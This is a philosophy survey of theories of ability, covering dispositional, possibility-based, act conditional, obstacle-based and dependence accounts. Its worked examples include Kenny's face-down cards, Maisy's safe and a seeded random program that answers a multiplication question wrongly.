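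Vetter and Jaster's last difficulty concerns reliability. Usain Bolt is able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but he nearly always fails when he tries. Something that is disposed to break when struck must break fairly often when struck, so Bolt seems to have an ability without the matching disposition. Vihvelin could reply that a very small proportion of successes is "suitable" for a world record. But by that standard, people would also be able to throw a six with a fair die. Nobody is able to do that in Mele's intentional sense, so something besides the proportion of successes must distinguish Bolt from the person with the die.

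Gilbert Ryle and Ernest Sosa suggest looking at success instead of trying. On one version of this idea, an ability is a disposition to do something well when one does it at all. This fits the poet, who writes excellent poems when writing at all. But for many actions the condition is trivially met, because doing the thing already counts as succeeding. Bolt meets it for running 100 metres in under five seconds, since he would succeed if he ran that fast, but he can't do it. Vetter and Jaster conclude that abilities are probably not dispositions, despite the similarity.

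### Vetter's potentialities

The dispositional theories considered so far all link two things, such as a blow and a breakage, or an attempt and an action. Barbara Vetter (2013, 2015) argues that the more basic kind of power, which she calls a potentiality, involves only one. A glass has the potentiality to break, whatever might set it off. Potentialities come in degrees. A champagne flute has the potentiality to break to a higher degree than a sturdy mug, and we call a thing fragile when the degree is high enough for our purposes. Vetter also reverses the usual order of explanation. On her view, what happens in other possible worlds doesn't explain what a thing has the potential to do, because facts about potentialities are more fundamental than facts about those worlds.

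On this view, an ability is a kind of potentiality that an agent has, which removes the difficulties about triggers. The poet has the potentiality to write poems whether or not trying brings them about. The packed glass is no longer a puzzle either, because no conditional has to be true of it.

It is harder to explain why some potentialities are abilities and others are not. The comatose patient presumably still has some potentiality to raise her arm, much as the packed glass has the potentiality to break, so we still need to explain the sense in which she can't raise it. Potentiality also follows the logic of possibility. If something has the potentiality to do one of two things, it has the potentiality to do the first or the potentiality to do the second. Ability doesn't seem to work like that. On request, Anthony Kenny can pick a card that is either red or black, but without seeing the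 faces he can't pick a red one on request, or a black one. Vetter therefore has to look outside potentiality for the explanation, and she herself doubts that doing without a trigger leads to a better dispositional account of ability.

### Steward's two-way powers

Helen Steward (2012, 2020) thinks that agents have two-way powers, which they can exercise or not exercise at a given moment even if everything that has happened up to then stays the same. A glass has only one-way powers, which take effect whenever the conditions are right. Actions are exercises of two-way powers, so it is natural to think of an ability to act as a two-way power.

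This deals directly with Clarke's complaint. If someone can raise her arm or leave it where it is, with everything before that moment fixed, it is easy to see why raising it is up to her. Sam lacks this power today, and so does the comatose patient. An agent who has the power doesn't need to begin by trying. Steward's examples include the scratching, shuffling and jiggling that people do without deciding to.

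But two-way powers are incompatible with determinism. If the past and the laws of nature leave only one outcome open, nobody can do either of two things while the past stays fixed. Steward accepts this, and argues that determinism would rule out agency altogether. Someone who finds it obvious that people could still swim and speak French in a deterministic world will take this as a reason to reject the theory. Two open outcomes are also not enough for control. As Clarke points out, if chance helped to settle whether a vase breaks, the outcome still wouldn't be up to the vase. Steward needs the agent herself to settle what happens, which is close to what a theory of ability was meant to explain.

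Two-way powers also leave out much of what we mean by skill. A golfer may have the power to putt or not to putt, but whether the ball goes in depends on her aim and the tremor in her wrist. A tennis player miles from a court can't exercise a power to serve right now, so her general ability to serve needs a separate explanation.

### Maier's options

John Maier (2018, 2022) supplies such an explanation by starting from specific ability. An option is an act open to an agent at a particular time. The tennis player has the option to serve when she is on court and loses it when she goes home. According to Maier, having a general ability means having a certain pattern of options. Vetter reports an earlier version (2015) in which someone has the ability to do A if doing A is an option for her in a sufficient proportion of possible worlds.

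Dispositionalists usually work in the other direction, starting with a general ability and adding an opportunity to get a specific one. Sam's loose nerve showed how this can go wrong, since he seemed to have both but could not raise his arm. Maier can say that raising his arm is not among Sam's options today, but that Sam still has the general ability because it is an option on most days. The same goes for Ben in his chair and for a famous juggler in a coma. Maier doesn't need to decide whether the coma has destroyed a mechanism or only blocked its trigger.

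But Maier doesn't explain what makes an act an option. He treats options as basic and denies that we can define them by what happens in other possible worlds. So his theory doesn't give the account of ability in other terms that the conditional analysis promised. Dispositionalists are not clearly better off. Clarke observes that Vihvelin's test cases must be free of masks for the ability in question, and that nobody has said which things are masks without mentioning the ability they mask.

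This leaves open whether holing the putt was an option for the golfer. If it was, then an agent can try to take an option and fail, and we need to know how likely success must be for something to count as an option. If it wasn't, then perhaps her only option was to hit the ball towards the hole, and a general ability to hole putts must consist of more than a pattern of options. We also need to limit which situations the pattern covers, since Marty has plenty of options to memorise cards in quiet rooms but few in noisy ones.

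## Ability as possibility, given certain facts

"Marty can memorise a pack of cards" is true if we are thinking of quiet rooms and false if we are thinking of noisy ones, but the sentence doesn't specify which. On one influential theory, every statement about ability is incomplete in this way. "She can do it" means that it is possible for her to do it given certain facts, and which facts those are depends on the conversation.

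### Speaking Finnish

Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, explained "can" in these terms by comparing himself with an ape. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule that out. Lewis's larynx and nervous system didn't, so relative to those facts he could speak Finnish. But he couldn't speak it relative to a larger set of facts, which included that he had never learned the language. Lewis thought "able", "ability", "capacity" and "power" depend on the chosen facts in the same way, so using a different word doesn't settle which facts matter.

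In terms of accessible worlds, which agree with the facts speakers hold fixed, the rule is short:

"S can do A" is true if and only if S does A in at least one accessible world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the conditional analysis is roughly a special case of this rule, in which the only worlds that count are the most similar ones where S tries to do A. The general rule lets speakers choose other worlds, which helps with the coma and the missed putt. If they hold the coma fixed, there is no accessible world where the patient raises her arm, so she can't raise it. If they let the tremor in the golfer's wrist vary, she holes the putt in some accessible worlds, so she could have holed it although she missed. Lewis agreed that people often fail at things they are able to do, since "lack of luck is not a temporary lack of ability".

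Lewis used the rule to solve a puzzle about time travel. Tim goes back to 1921 to shoot his grandfather, who died in bed in 1957. Tim has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear shot from twenty yards, so it seems he can kill Grandfather. But Grandfather survived 1921, so it also seems he can't. Lewis replied that each claim is true relative to a different set of facts, and that we get a contradiction only if we switch sets partway through the argument. In ordinary cases we ignore facts about what happens later. If a sniper misses his target in 1921, nobody cites the target's survival until 1934 as proof that the sniper couldn't have hit him. Lewis accused fatalists, who argue that we can do only what we will do, of relying on facts about the future by disguising them as facts about the past.

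### Kratzer's rule

Angelika Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, developed a similar idea into a theory of the two words in all their uses. Something must be so if it follows from the relevant facts, and it can be so if it is compatible with them. In *The Notional Category of Modality* (1981, revised 2012), Kratzer added a ranking of worlds. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, apply the resulting rule to ability, and in slightly simplified notation it has these parts:

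- w is the world where we are asking whether the statement is true.
- f(w) is the set of facts that speakers hold fixed, which linguists call the modal base. ⋂f(w) is the set of worlds where all those facts hold.
- g(w) is a set of standards, such as norms or goals, which linguists call the ordering source. One world ranks at least as high as another if it meets every standard in g(w) that the other one meets.
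- BEST(f, g, w) is the set of worlds in ⋂f(w) that no other world in ⋂f(w) outranks.

"S can do A" is true at w if and only if S does A in at least one world in BEST(f, g, w).

S can do A if S does A in at least one of the highest-ranked worlds that agree with the fixed facts. S must do A if S does A in all of them, which is why "I must sneeze" means "I can't not sneeze". If no standards are relevant, all the worlds rank equally and the rule is the same as Lewis's.

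In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) gives an example where the ranking matters: "I can't come to the party; I have to look after my children." Nothing physically prevents the speaker from going, so the fixed facts allow worlds where she goes and neglects the children. But those worlds rank below the ones where she meets her obligations. The sentence is true because she doesn't go to the party in any of the highest-ranked worlds.

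To explain most claims about ability, we need only specify which facts we hold fixed. In another of Schwarz's examples, Charley, a skilled pianist, is on an Arctic expedition with no piano. Like the tennis player without a racquet, he has the general ability but lacks the specific one. The same rule gives both results, because playing is possible given his training and the state of his hands, but not if we also hold fixed the lack of a piano.

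The same rule covers uses that fit neither label. If Charley had a disability and we wanted to know which instruments it would allow him to learn, "Charley can play the piano" might be true before his first lesson. When he lands at the airport on his way home, he might say he is glad that he can play the piano again, although there is still no piano nearby. Schwarz finds it hard to believe that "can" has a separate meaning for each of these uses.

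Mandelkern and colleagues think instead that "can" ascribes a specific ability, and that an unspoken "generally" turns this into a general ability. Schwarz's example of Usain Bolt is hard to reconcile with this view. Bolt could run 100 metres in under ten seconds, but at most times he wasn't in a position to do so, because he had just woken up or eaten, or was on a plane. Kratzer's rule fits the example because it requires only that he does it in some of the worlds that agree with the facts about his physique, and these can be worlds where conditions are unusually good.

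### A program with a fixed seed

A computer program shows how much depends on the choice of facts. Suppose that a program answers questions and makes some of its choices at random. The randomness comes from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence of apparently random choices. The output then depends only on the program P, the input x and the seed s:

output = P(x, s)

Someone asks the program "What is 17 times 24?" with the seed set to 5, and it answers 398, but the right answer is 408. If we hold the program, the question and the seed fixed, and assume the computer is working properly, the program answers 398 in every accessible world. Relative to those facts, it can't answer correctly or do anything else except what it actually does. The Megarians thought the same about builders.

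Anyone who says that this program could have done better must therefore let the seed or the input vary. If the seed may vary, the claim is true if P(x, s′) = 408 for some other seed s′. If the seed stays at 5 and the input may vary, the claim is true if some other wording of the question gets the answer 408, perhaps one that also asks for the working. Either claim may be true without the other. The new wordings need limits too, because a program that can't do arithmetic would pass if we let the input be "Repeat the number 408". We could also let the program itself vary, for instance by training it further, but then "it can multiply" means only what "I can speak Finnish" meant when Lewis compared himself with the ape.

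Philosophers also have to choose which facts to hold fixed when they discuss free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal by Peter van Inwagen to hold fixed the whole past and the laws of nature. If determinism is true, this is like fixing a program, its input and its random seed, and nobody can do anything except what they actually do. Christian List (2014) instead holds fixed the facts about people as agents, but not all the underlying physical details, which may leave several actions open.

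Letting the seed vary is a similar move, but Lewis's reply to the fatalist doesn't justify it. The seed isn't a disguised fact about the future, because it was already set when the program began to answer. The purpose of the question is a better justification. An engineer who wants to reproduce the error should keep the seed fixed, while a user deciding whether to ask again should let it vary.

But once the seed varies, the rule requires only one success. A program that printed a random three-digit number would count as able to answer the question if at least one seed produced 408.

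### A red card or a black card

Anthony Kenny (1975) argued that ability isn't any kind of possibility. His main evidence was the face-down pack of cards, from which he can pick a red or black card on request, but not a red one and not a black one. The possibility rule doesn't allow this combination. Suppose that there are only two relevant worlds, r, where he picks a red card, and b, where he picks a black one. The contradiction takes five steps:

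1. Kenny can pick a card that is red or black.
2. By the rule, there is an accessible world where he picks a card that is red or black.
3. That world is either r or b.
4. If it is r, he picks a red card in an accessible world, so by the rule he can pick a red card. If it is b, he can pick a black card for the same reason.
5. So he can pick a red card or he can pick a black card, which contradicts what we said about him.

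Holding different facts fixed doesn't help, because this only changes which worlds are accessible, and there are just four possibilities:

| Accessible worlds | Can pick red or black | Can pick red | Can pick black |
|---|---|---|---|
| r and b | true | true | true |
| r only | true | true | false |
| b only | true | false | true |
| neither | false | false | false |

Kenny needs a case where "can do A or B" is true but "can do A" and "can do B" are both false. Kratzer's ranking can't produce one either, because it only removes worlds. Some logics of possibility are weak enough to avoid Kenny's other objection, about a lucky dart throw, but even the weakest standard one lets us infer "can do A or can do B" from "can do A or B".

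A defender of the rule can say that Kenny is able to pick a red card, because there are red cards within reach and nothing stops him from taking one, even though he doesn't know which they are. Schwarz admits that the longer he thinks about "You can draw a red card", the more inclined he is to call it true, but he thinks that it also has a false reading and that we normally hear it that way.

Loets, in *Inexact Ability*, has doubts about the other half of the evidence. Kenny's second version of the argument is about a darts novice who can hit the board but can't hit the top half or the bottom half at will. Loets finds that "I'm able to hit the top or hit the bottom", considered on its own, isn't obviously true of this player, and that anyone who accepts it is tempted to accept "I'm able to hit the top or I'm able to hit the bottom" as well.

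But Loets also has an example that doesn't depend on the word "or". Most of us are able to raise our voices, but not by a precise number of decibels, even though whenever we raise them, we do so by some precise amount. Under the possibility rule, if someone raises her voice by exactly 6.2 decibels in an accessible world, then she is able to raise it by exactly 6.2 decibels. So the problem seems real, however we interpret the sentences about cards.

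### Brown's clusters

Mark Brown (1988), in *On the logic of ability*, kept possible worlds but changed the rule. Instead of single accessible worlds, he used sets of worlds, or clusters. We can think of each cluster as what one of the agent's actions leaves open. If N(w) is the collection of clusters that are relevant at w, then:

"S can bring it about that A" is true at w if and only if there is a cluster K in N(w) such that A is true at every world in K.

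So there must be some action that ensures the result in every way that things outside the agent's control could turn out. The original rule has only the "some", without the "every".

When the cards are face down, taking one leaves open both r and b, so the only cluster is {r, b}. Kenny picks a red or black card in both worlds, so he is able to pick a red or black card. But he picks a red card in only one of them, so he isn't able to pick a red card, and the same is true of black. This is the missing row of the table. If someone turns the cards face up, Kenny can aim for a particular colour, which adds the clusters {r} and {b}, and he becomes able to pick a red card and able to pick a black one. If every cluster contained just one world, Brown's rule would be the same as Lewis's.

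The rule also handles the case of the raised voice. Speaking up leaves many possible worlds open, and the voice rises by a precise amount in each, but that amount differs between worlds.

Mandelkern and colleagues object that Brown's rule gives the wrong meaning to "cannot but". If Ginger cannot but eat another biscuit, she is compelled to eat one. On Kratzer's rule, the sentence means that she eats one in every accessible world, which sounds right. On Brown's rule, it means only that none of her actions ensures that she doesn't eat one, so she might eat one whatever she does. In the case of the face-down cards, Brown's rule would imply that Kenny cannot but pick a red card and also cannot but pick a black one. Brown accepted that the counterpart of "can" is something like "might", but this is a real problem for the rule, since people normally use "cannot but" to express compulsion.

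Requiring success in every world of a cluster is also very strict. However well the golfer strikes the ball, the cluster includes a few worlds where her wrist trembles and she misses, so by this standard she can't hole even the easiest putt. A program that multiplied correctly with 999 seeds out of 1,000 would count as unable to multiply. We could leave the unlucky worlds out of the cluster, but we would need a reason to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions more recent theories in Brown's style that require reliable enough success across nearby worlds.

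### Who chooses the facts

All these rules rely on context, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether context can explain as much as they need it to. It seems odd that a person's abilities should depend on the interests of whoever is talking about her. The natural reply is that context affects only which property a speaker ascribes. Charley has the same training and lacks a piano no matter who is discussing him.

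Schwarz says that Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata because of the dexterity and muscle memory he developed over years of practice, and that the rule's mention of other possible worlds is just a convenient way to describe this. That seems right, but it makes the theory less ambitious. The theory explains what people mean when they ascribe an ability, but another theory, perhaps one about dispositions, is needed to explain what the ability consists in.

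Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, reports an objection from James Van Cleve. A man facing a crocodile wants to know whether he can escape. If no set of facts is better than any other, the only answer is that he can relative to some facts and can't relative to others. Lewis would have agreed that any answer is relative to some set of facts, but the man's situation gives him a good reason to prefer one set. He should hold fixed his own speed, the crocodile's speed and the distance to the nearest tree, and leave open what he decides to do.

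Garrett's own objection is that some sets of facts include too little to support any claim about ability. Garrett's speaking Finnish is compatible with the fact that Trump is President, but nobody would say that Garrett can speak Finnish relative to that fact. Lewis could answer that no normal conversation would supply that fact alone. But his view would then depend mostly on an account of which facts are relevant, and Lewis gave only examples.

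### Opening a safe

Even a sensible choice of facts may not capture control. Garrett notes that Lewis's lack of training doesn't logically rule out his speaking Finnish. Adding the laws of nature doesn't rule it out completely either, since someone who has never studied the language might happen to make all the right sounds. One could reply that this wouldn't count as speaking Finnish, but Schwarz has an example where that reply isn't available. Maisy is standing in front of a safe and doesn't know the combination, which is 448-961-5237. The following sentences seem to differ in truth:

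- Maisy can dial 448-961-5237. (true)
- Maisy can open the safe. (false)

Since Maisy can dial that number, there is an accessible world where she does, and in that world the safe opens. So by the possibility rule she can open it. Holding her ignorance fixed makes no difference, because she could still dial the right number by luck. A ranking that excluded lucky worlds would also make it false that she can dial 448-961-5237, because every world where she deliberately dials it without knowing the combination is one where she opens the safe by luck. Schwarz says he can't see a natural choice of facts or ranking that would work, but he doesn't claim to have proved that there is none.

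Mandelkern and colleagues consider ranking worlds by how normal they are. They imagine Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard but insists she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. If worlds where she hits it are too abnormal to count, the rule no longer makes her boast true. But it would be just as abnormal for Susie to say "The world is everything that is the case", so the rule would also imply that she can't say it, when she clearly can. Holding fixed what is within Susie's power wouldn't help either, since the rule was supposed to explain that.

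Brown's rule does better, but only if we choose the clusters carefully. If we hold the combination fixed, Maisy opens the safe in every world where she dials 448-961-5237, so the rule counts her as able to open it. Similarly, if the top card is red and we hold the order of the pack fixed, taking the top card ensures a red one. To avoid these results, we must include worlds with different combinations or card orders in the clusters, because Maisy and Kenny don't know which worlds they are in.

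But ignorance doesn't always remove an ability. Schwarz describes Dotty, who is in a room with one door. The door is unlocked, but she believes it is locked. She can open it just by deciding to. If her clusters included every world she can't rule out, they would include worlds where the door is locked, and Brown's rule would imply that she can't open it. So Dotty's clusters have to keep the state of the lock fixed, although Maisy's have to let the combination vary. The relevant difference seems to be that Dotty knows how to open the door if it can be opened at all, while Maisy has no idea which number to dial.

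## Ability as an available action that leads to success

Nothing stops Maisy from dialling 448-961-5237, but she has no reason to pick that number over any other. Perhaps an action makes someone able to do something only if she could sensibly choose it for that purpose. Mandelkern and colleagues build this idea into a new conditional theory, the act conditional analysis:

S can do A if and only if there is some practically available action B such that S would do A if S tried to do B.

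B is often A itself. Chisholm's 1964 version already allowed B to differ from A, as Kittle points out, so only the requirement that B be practically available is new.

### "Can" and "cannot but"

In slightly simplified notation, the theory has these parts:

- w is the world in question, as in Kratzer's rule, and c is the conversation we are having.
- Av(S, c, w) is the set of actions that count as practically available to S.
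- f(S tries B, w) is the world most similar to w in which S tries to do B.

"S can do A" is true at w if and only if, for at least one B in Av(S, c, w), S does A at f(S tries B, w).

"S cannot but do A" is true at w if and only if, for every B in Av(S, c, w), S does A at f(S tries B, w).

The second clause follows from the first:

1. "S cannot but do A" means that it is false that S can refrain from doing A.
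2. So, by the first clause, there is no available action such that S would refrain from A if she tried it.
3. In the most similar world where she tries a given action, she either does A or refrains from it.
4. So whichever available action she tries, she does A.

Step 3 relies on Stalnaker's assumption that exactly one world is most similar. If several worlds could tie for most similar, the clause would mean only that she might do A whatever she tried, which is too weak to amount to compulsion.

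The simple conditional analysis goes wrong here. Suppose that someone has wired the buttons in a lift the wrong way round, so that button 1 takes John to the basement and button B takes him to the first floor. On the simple analysis, "John cannot but go to the first floor" means that he would go there if he tried not to, which is true because he would press B. By the same reasoning, he cannot but go to the basement. Both claims are false, and the new clause correctly makes them false, because whichever of the two floors John tried to reach, he would end up on the other.

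### Which actions are available

As a rule, an action is available if S could reasonably decide on it with the aim of doing A or of not doing A. Normally this means she knows it is a way of doing one or the other. Mandelkern and colleagues offer this as a rough guide because they think the conversation partly determines what counts as available.

Mandelkern and colleagues replace the safe in their own version of the example with a plane that is losing height. Lizzie has a hundred buttons in front of her. One turns on the autopilot, and the rest ignite the fuel. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot and Lizzie says "I can!", they will rightly blame her when they learn that she doesn't know which button to press. Suppose it is the seventh. Pressing the seventh button isn't available to her as a way of turning on the autopilot, because she doesn't know that it would do that.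 Turning on the autopilot is available to her, but nothing determines which button she would press if she tried. They therefore treat her claim as neither clearly true nor clearly false.

The same reasoning applies to Maisy. If she tried to open the safe, she would dial some number or other, so it isn't clearly true that she can open it. (Schwarz calls the claim that she can simply false.) But she can dial 448-961-5237, because she knows how to do that when dialling that number is her aim. So the set of available actions depends on which action we are asking about.

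This theory puzzlingly implies that Maisy can open the safe if she can dial that number, since dialling it opens the safe. Mandelkern and colleagues accept the inference as long as the conversational context stays fixed. They say we react differently to the two sentences because mentioning the number makes dialling it available. In support, they imagine someone arguing that Lizzie can press the first button, and the second, and so on, that one of these is the right one, and that she can therefore press the right one. A listener who had denied that she could succeed might well concede that she can.

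In another sense, Maisy can open the safe. A bystander who knows the code might say, "She can open it, she just has to dial 448-961-5237." So Mandelkern and colleagues distinguish two readings of "can". On the subjective reading, we consider only what S knows about her situation, while on the objective reading we consider all the relevant facts. The objective reading still requires more than the bare possibility of success. Suppose an expert darts player and a small child are both using darts that are heavier than they realise. It sounds true that the expert can hit the bullseye and just has to allow for the weight, but this doesn't sound true of the child, even though she might hit it by luck.

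The theory also uses availability to handle the red sweets. If the woman's aversion is so strong that we can't take seriously the possibility of her trying to take one, then taking one isn't available to her, and she can't do it even though she would succeed if she tried. A milder case is someone who turns down a dinner invitation by saying, "I'm not able to come, I'm going to a film." He treats dinner as unavailable because he has decided on the film. His friend can reply, "Of course you're able to, just skip the film", which makes dinner available again.

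The graceful dancer counts as able to dance gracefully because following the music is available to her. Strictly, she must also know that following the music makes her graceful. If she has never noticed this, the theory implies that she is able to dance gracefully only on the objective reading, which seems odd given that she dances gracefully most weekends.

### Claims not tied to one occasion

These clauses are about a particular occasion. With the unspoken "generally" that turns them into claims about general abilities, the rule is:

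"S can generally do A" is true if and only if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, S has an available action such that S would do A if S tried that action.

The action determines which situations are normal. For "George can make great ratatouille", the normal situations are those where he has the ingredients and a kitchen. The proportion of normal situations in which someone must succeed may be low, just as "rats carry plague" may be true although few rats carry it. So the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a very difficult shot even if he misses it about half the time.

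The position of "generally" also affects the meaning. "John can speak Greek" may mean that there is normally something John can do to speak Greek, or that there is something he can do now, such as taking lessons, after which he would normally speak it. In his comparison with the ape, Lewis explained the same ambiguity by changing which facts we hold fixed.

A miss on a particular occasion is harder to explain. Suppose a good golfer aims to the left of a tree and a freak gust carries the ball away, but aiming to the right would have worked. On the objective reading, she was able to make the shot. If a player misses because he isn't concentrating, he may not have tried the precise movement that would have worked, in which case he was able to make the shot too. But if he is too tired to make the right movement, and nothing else would have worked, he wasn't able to make that shot.

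The golfer whose wrist trembled seems to be like the tired player, in that she tried the right stroke and her body failed to carry it out. On this theory, she was able to hole that putt only if some other available stroke would have gone in. Aiming slightly to one side might have cancelled out the tremor, but that seems the wrong reason to say she could have holed it. We meant that her ordinary stroke was good enough.

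### The woman who does not know about her aversion

Kittle argues that the red sweets are still a problem for the theory. People can have a phobia without realising it. Suppose the woman's aversion is strong enough to stop her trying to take a sweet, but not to stop her deciding to. She could reasonably decide to take one, and she would take one if she tried. The theory then implies that she can take one, but she can't.

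Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, use a similar case, in which a well-meaning therapist has misled a woman into thinking that she has no aversion. They note that the objective reading gives the right answer, that she can't take a sweet, because a full description of her situation includes the aversion. But this isn't a full defence of the theory, which also needs the subjective reading to explain why Maisy can't open the safe. Both readings should be available in both cases. We hear a sense in which Maisy can open the safe, but it is hard to hear any sense in which the woman can take a sweet. Mandelkern and colleagues would have to explain why her ignorance of the aversion doesn't give us one.

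Kittle thinks no added condition can help. If trying is simply acting, as O'Shaughnessy held, then asking whether someone is able to try is asking whether she is able to act, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. There will be counterexamples unless the extra condition captures what it is to be able to try, in which case it could serve as the whole theory without the conditional.

In 1967 Chisholm added the condition that nothing be sufficient to prevent the attempt, but this condition also has counterexamples. In Kittle's example, Kasumi has a 0.01 percent chance of getting a phone call at 1:05 telling her that she has won a car in a draw she doesn't know she entered, but the call never comes. Nothing makes it impossible for her to try to claim the prize at 1:06, and she would get it if she tried, but claiming it is never in her power.

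The second half of Kittle's dilemma seems too strong, because a theory can take some abilities for granted and still explain others. Even if we already knew what John was able to try in the lift, we would still need the conditional to work out where he would end up.

Kittle also objects to the appeal to normal situations. An army officer who asks whether a bridge can hold a company marching in step wants to know about unusual conditions. Kittle argues that the speaker's intentions determine which conditions matter. Mandelkern and colleagues could accept this, but then "normal" would mean little more than "the ones the speaker has in mind".

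Another difficulty is that some things have abilities but can't try to do anything. Mandelkern and colleagues explain "this elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds" by saying that enough normal people could get it to do so. Kittle replies that an asteroid may be able to cause a mass extinction even if nothing anyone could try would make it do so.

### Poor semantics or poor metaphysics

Some of these objections are that the theory gives the wrong answer about whether a sentence is true, which is a matter of semantics. Others are that it doesn't explain what an ability is, which is a matter of metaphysics. Kearl and Wallace take this distinction from Maier and are mainly interested in the metaphysics.

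Their main complaint concerns basic actions, such as raising one's arm, which we perform without doing anything else in order to perform them. On the act conditional analysis, a golfer can make a shot because she can aim in a certain way. But the analysis doesn't explain what makes her able to aim that way, or to try to. It also makes the ability to try very easy to have. If B is an action available to S, then S could try B, and in doing so she would be trying to do B. So the analysis implies that she can try to do B.

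Kearl and Wallace also mention actions that don't seem to involve trying, such as an improviser's instant response to a partner on stage. A defender could say that the improviser tries without being aware of it. Kearl and Wallace answer that if trying is that easy, the ability to try can't also be the basis for explaining our other abilities.

Mandelkern and colleagues don't have to answer this metaphysical complaint to defend their stated aim, which is "elucidation, not reductive analysis". A theory of what "can" means may rely on an ordinary understanding of which actions are open to someone, provided that it gives the right verdicts. They do have to answer the semantic objections, including the case of the woman who doesn't know about her aversion. The metaphysical complaint would matter if they used the theory to settle whether people have free will, since their opponents would ask whether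 anyone could have tried to do otherwise. But they suggest only that the theory may help to explain our intuitions about freedom.

Kearl and Wallace conclude that philosophers should explain basic abilities first and base the semantics on that explanation, perhaps starting from Vetter's potentialities or Maier's options.

### Lewis and obstacles

Lewis wanted an account of ability that would allow people to have done otherwise even if determinism is true. He died in 2001, leaving only some notes for a paper. In these notes, Lewis (2020), in *Outline of “Nihil Obstat”*, rejects the conditional analysis and proposes:

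S is able to do A if and only if there is some basic action such that doing it would be doing A, and there is no obstacle to doing it.

An obstacle is something that would cause S not to do the action, and that would still be there if things were slightly different. Shackles, paralysis and phobias are obstacles. Bad luck isn't an obstacle, even when tiny details of the situation make failure inevitable. Lewis's example is Lloyd, an Australian Rules footballer who kicked 109 goals in a season and narrowly missed 60 times. Lloyd didn't lose his ability each time he missed.

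This is a better account of the missed putt. The tremor stopped the ball from going in, but it would have disappeared if things had been slightly different, so the golfer was able to hole the putt. The account also handles the red sweets. The woman's aversion is an obstacle whether or not she knows about it. And the dancer is able to dance gracefully if her movements are basic actions and nothing stands in their way. (If only tryings and decisions were basic, she would be a problem, and Lewis doesn't say exactly which actions are.)

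Lewis is undecided about whether a person must know which basic action would open the safe to be able to open it. He says we sometimes think so and sometimes don't. As evidence that the knowledge isn't required, he points out that the contents would be even safer if the lock were also on a timer, because someone without the code would then be unable to open the safe, in addition to not knowing how.

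Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle (2020), in *Nihil Obstat*, suggest that in some conversations ignorance of the code counts as an obstacle. Schwarz disagrees in a blog post, *Lewis's Nihil Obstat* (2020), because Maisy can clearly dial the right number, 448-961-5237, without knowing that it is the code. Schwarz thinks that we sometimes add a third condition, that S knows which basic action would work. This seems the better reading, but the condition needs careful wording because Dotty, who wrongly believes that her door is locked, doesn't know that turning the handle would open it. Schwarz therefore requires only that she know which action would work if anything under her control would.

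It is harder to say when a preference makes someone unable to act. Lewis says that he is able to order lager although he prefers bitter, but that an overwhelming preference would be an obstacle. Beebee and colleagues reply that even an overwhelming preference may depend on small details. If the barrel of bitter is nearly empty, it could easily have run out a moment earlier, and then someone who much prefers bitter might have ordered lager. Schwarz has the opposite worry, that Lewis's account counts people as unable to do too many things. We may be to blame for not doing something we strongly preferred not to do, and blame seems to require that we were able to do it.

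Kearl and Wallace say that Lewis also takes the ability to perform basic actions for granted. This charge is more serious against Lewis than against Mandelkern and colleagues because he, unlike them, wanted to explain what ability is. But it seems partly unfair, since Lewis does say that someone is able to perform a basic action when nothing would robustly prevent it. He doesn't explain what makes something a basic action, or how much difference counts as "a little different".

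Kirschbaum's (2025) conference abstract, also called *Nihil Obstat*, instead develops the outline as a description of how people decide who is able to do what. For a basic action, we check for obstacles by asking whether the person might do it, and how strictly we understand "might" depends on the kind of ability. Kirschbaum argues that some arguments against free will are no longer convincing once we see that we rely on this shortcut.

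### Santorio and dependence

Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, thinks that theories of ability shouldn't be based on actions. Steel is able to withstand great pressure but isn't an agent, and a person who has taken an antidote may be able to digest a poisonous mushroom, although digesting isn't an action. Santorio keeps the simple rule that S can do A if S does A in some accessible world, but adds that whether S does A must depend on S.

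The main evidence is that "able" has a strange logic. Suppose that Ava is throwing a dart for the first time. She might hit the target by luck, but it doesn't sound true that she is able to hit it on this throw. It doesn't sound right to say that she is not able to hit it either, because she might. Santorio finds the following pattern:

| From | We may infer | But not the other way round, because |
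|---|---|---|
| S is able to do A | It can happen that S does A | a beginner can hit the target by luck |
| S is not able to do A | It cannot happen that S does A | a baby in a secure carrier cannot fall, but "she is not able to fall" sounds wrong |

This pattern is impossible in ordinary logic. If "able" implies "can happen", then "cannot happen" should imply "not able", but the case of the baby seems to show that it doesn't.

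The same pattern occurs with other words that presuppose something. "Ben doesn't know that Clem won" implies that Clem won, but if Clem didn't win, it doesn't follow that Ben knows that Clem won. Both "Ben knows" and "Ben doesn't know" presuppose that Clem won, so neither is appropriate if he didn't. Santorio suggests that "able" and "not able" both presuppose that the outcome depends on S.

To say what this means, Santorio uses two sets of worlds. C contains the worlds that are possible given the actual circumstances. D contains worlds where S has the same inner make-up as in the actual world, the laws of nature hold, and so do certain background conditions, such as still air and an intention to throw. Then "S is able to do A" is:

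- true if S does A in every world in D, and at least one of those worlds is also in C;
- false if S does A in no world in C or D, and the two sets overlap;
- neither true nor false in other cases.

This explains the pattern. If the sentence is true, S does A in some world in C, so A can happen. If the sentence is false, S does A in no world in C, so A can't happen. The beginner hits the target in some worlds in D and misses in others, so it is neither true nor false that she is able to hit it. The carrier is secure, so the baby falls in no world in C. But D keeps the baby the same while letting the carrier vary, so she falls in some worlds in D and not in others.

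Santorio makes the idea of dependence precise with a causal model, a set of equations that show how some facts determine others. The variables in the darts example are I (an intention to throw), K (skill), L (luck), B (good background conditions), T (a good throw) and H (a hit). Each is 1 if the thing it represents is the case and 0 if it isn't.

T = min(I, max(K, L))

H = min(B, T)

The throw is good if the player intends to throw and is either skilled or lucky, and the dart hits if the throw is good and conditions are favourable. Suppose the player intends to throw (I = 1) and conditions are favourable (B = 1). A skilled player (K = 1) then hits the target (H = 1) whatever the value of L, while an unskilled player (K = 0) hits only with luck (L = 1). The player's own features therefore settle whether the dart hits only if the player is skilled.

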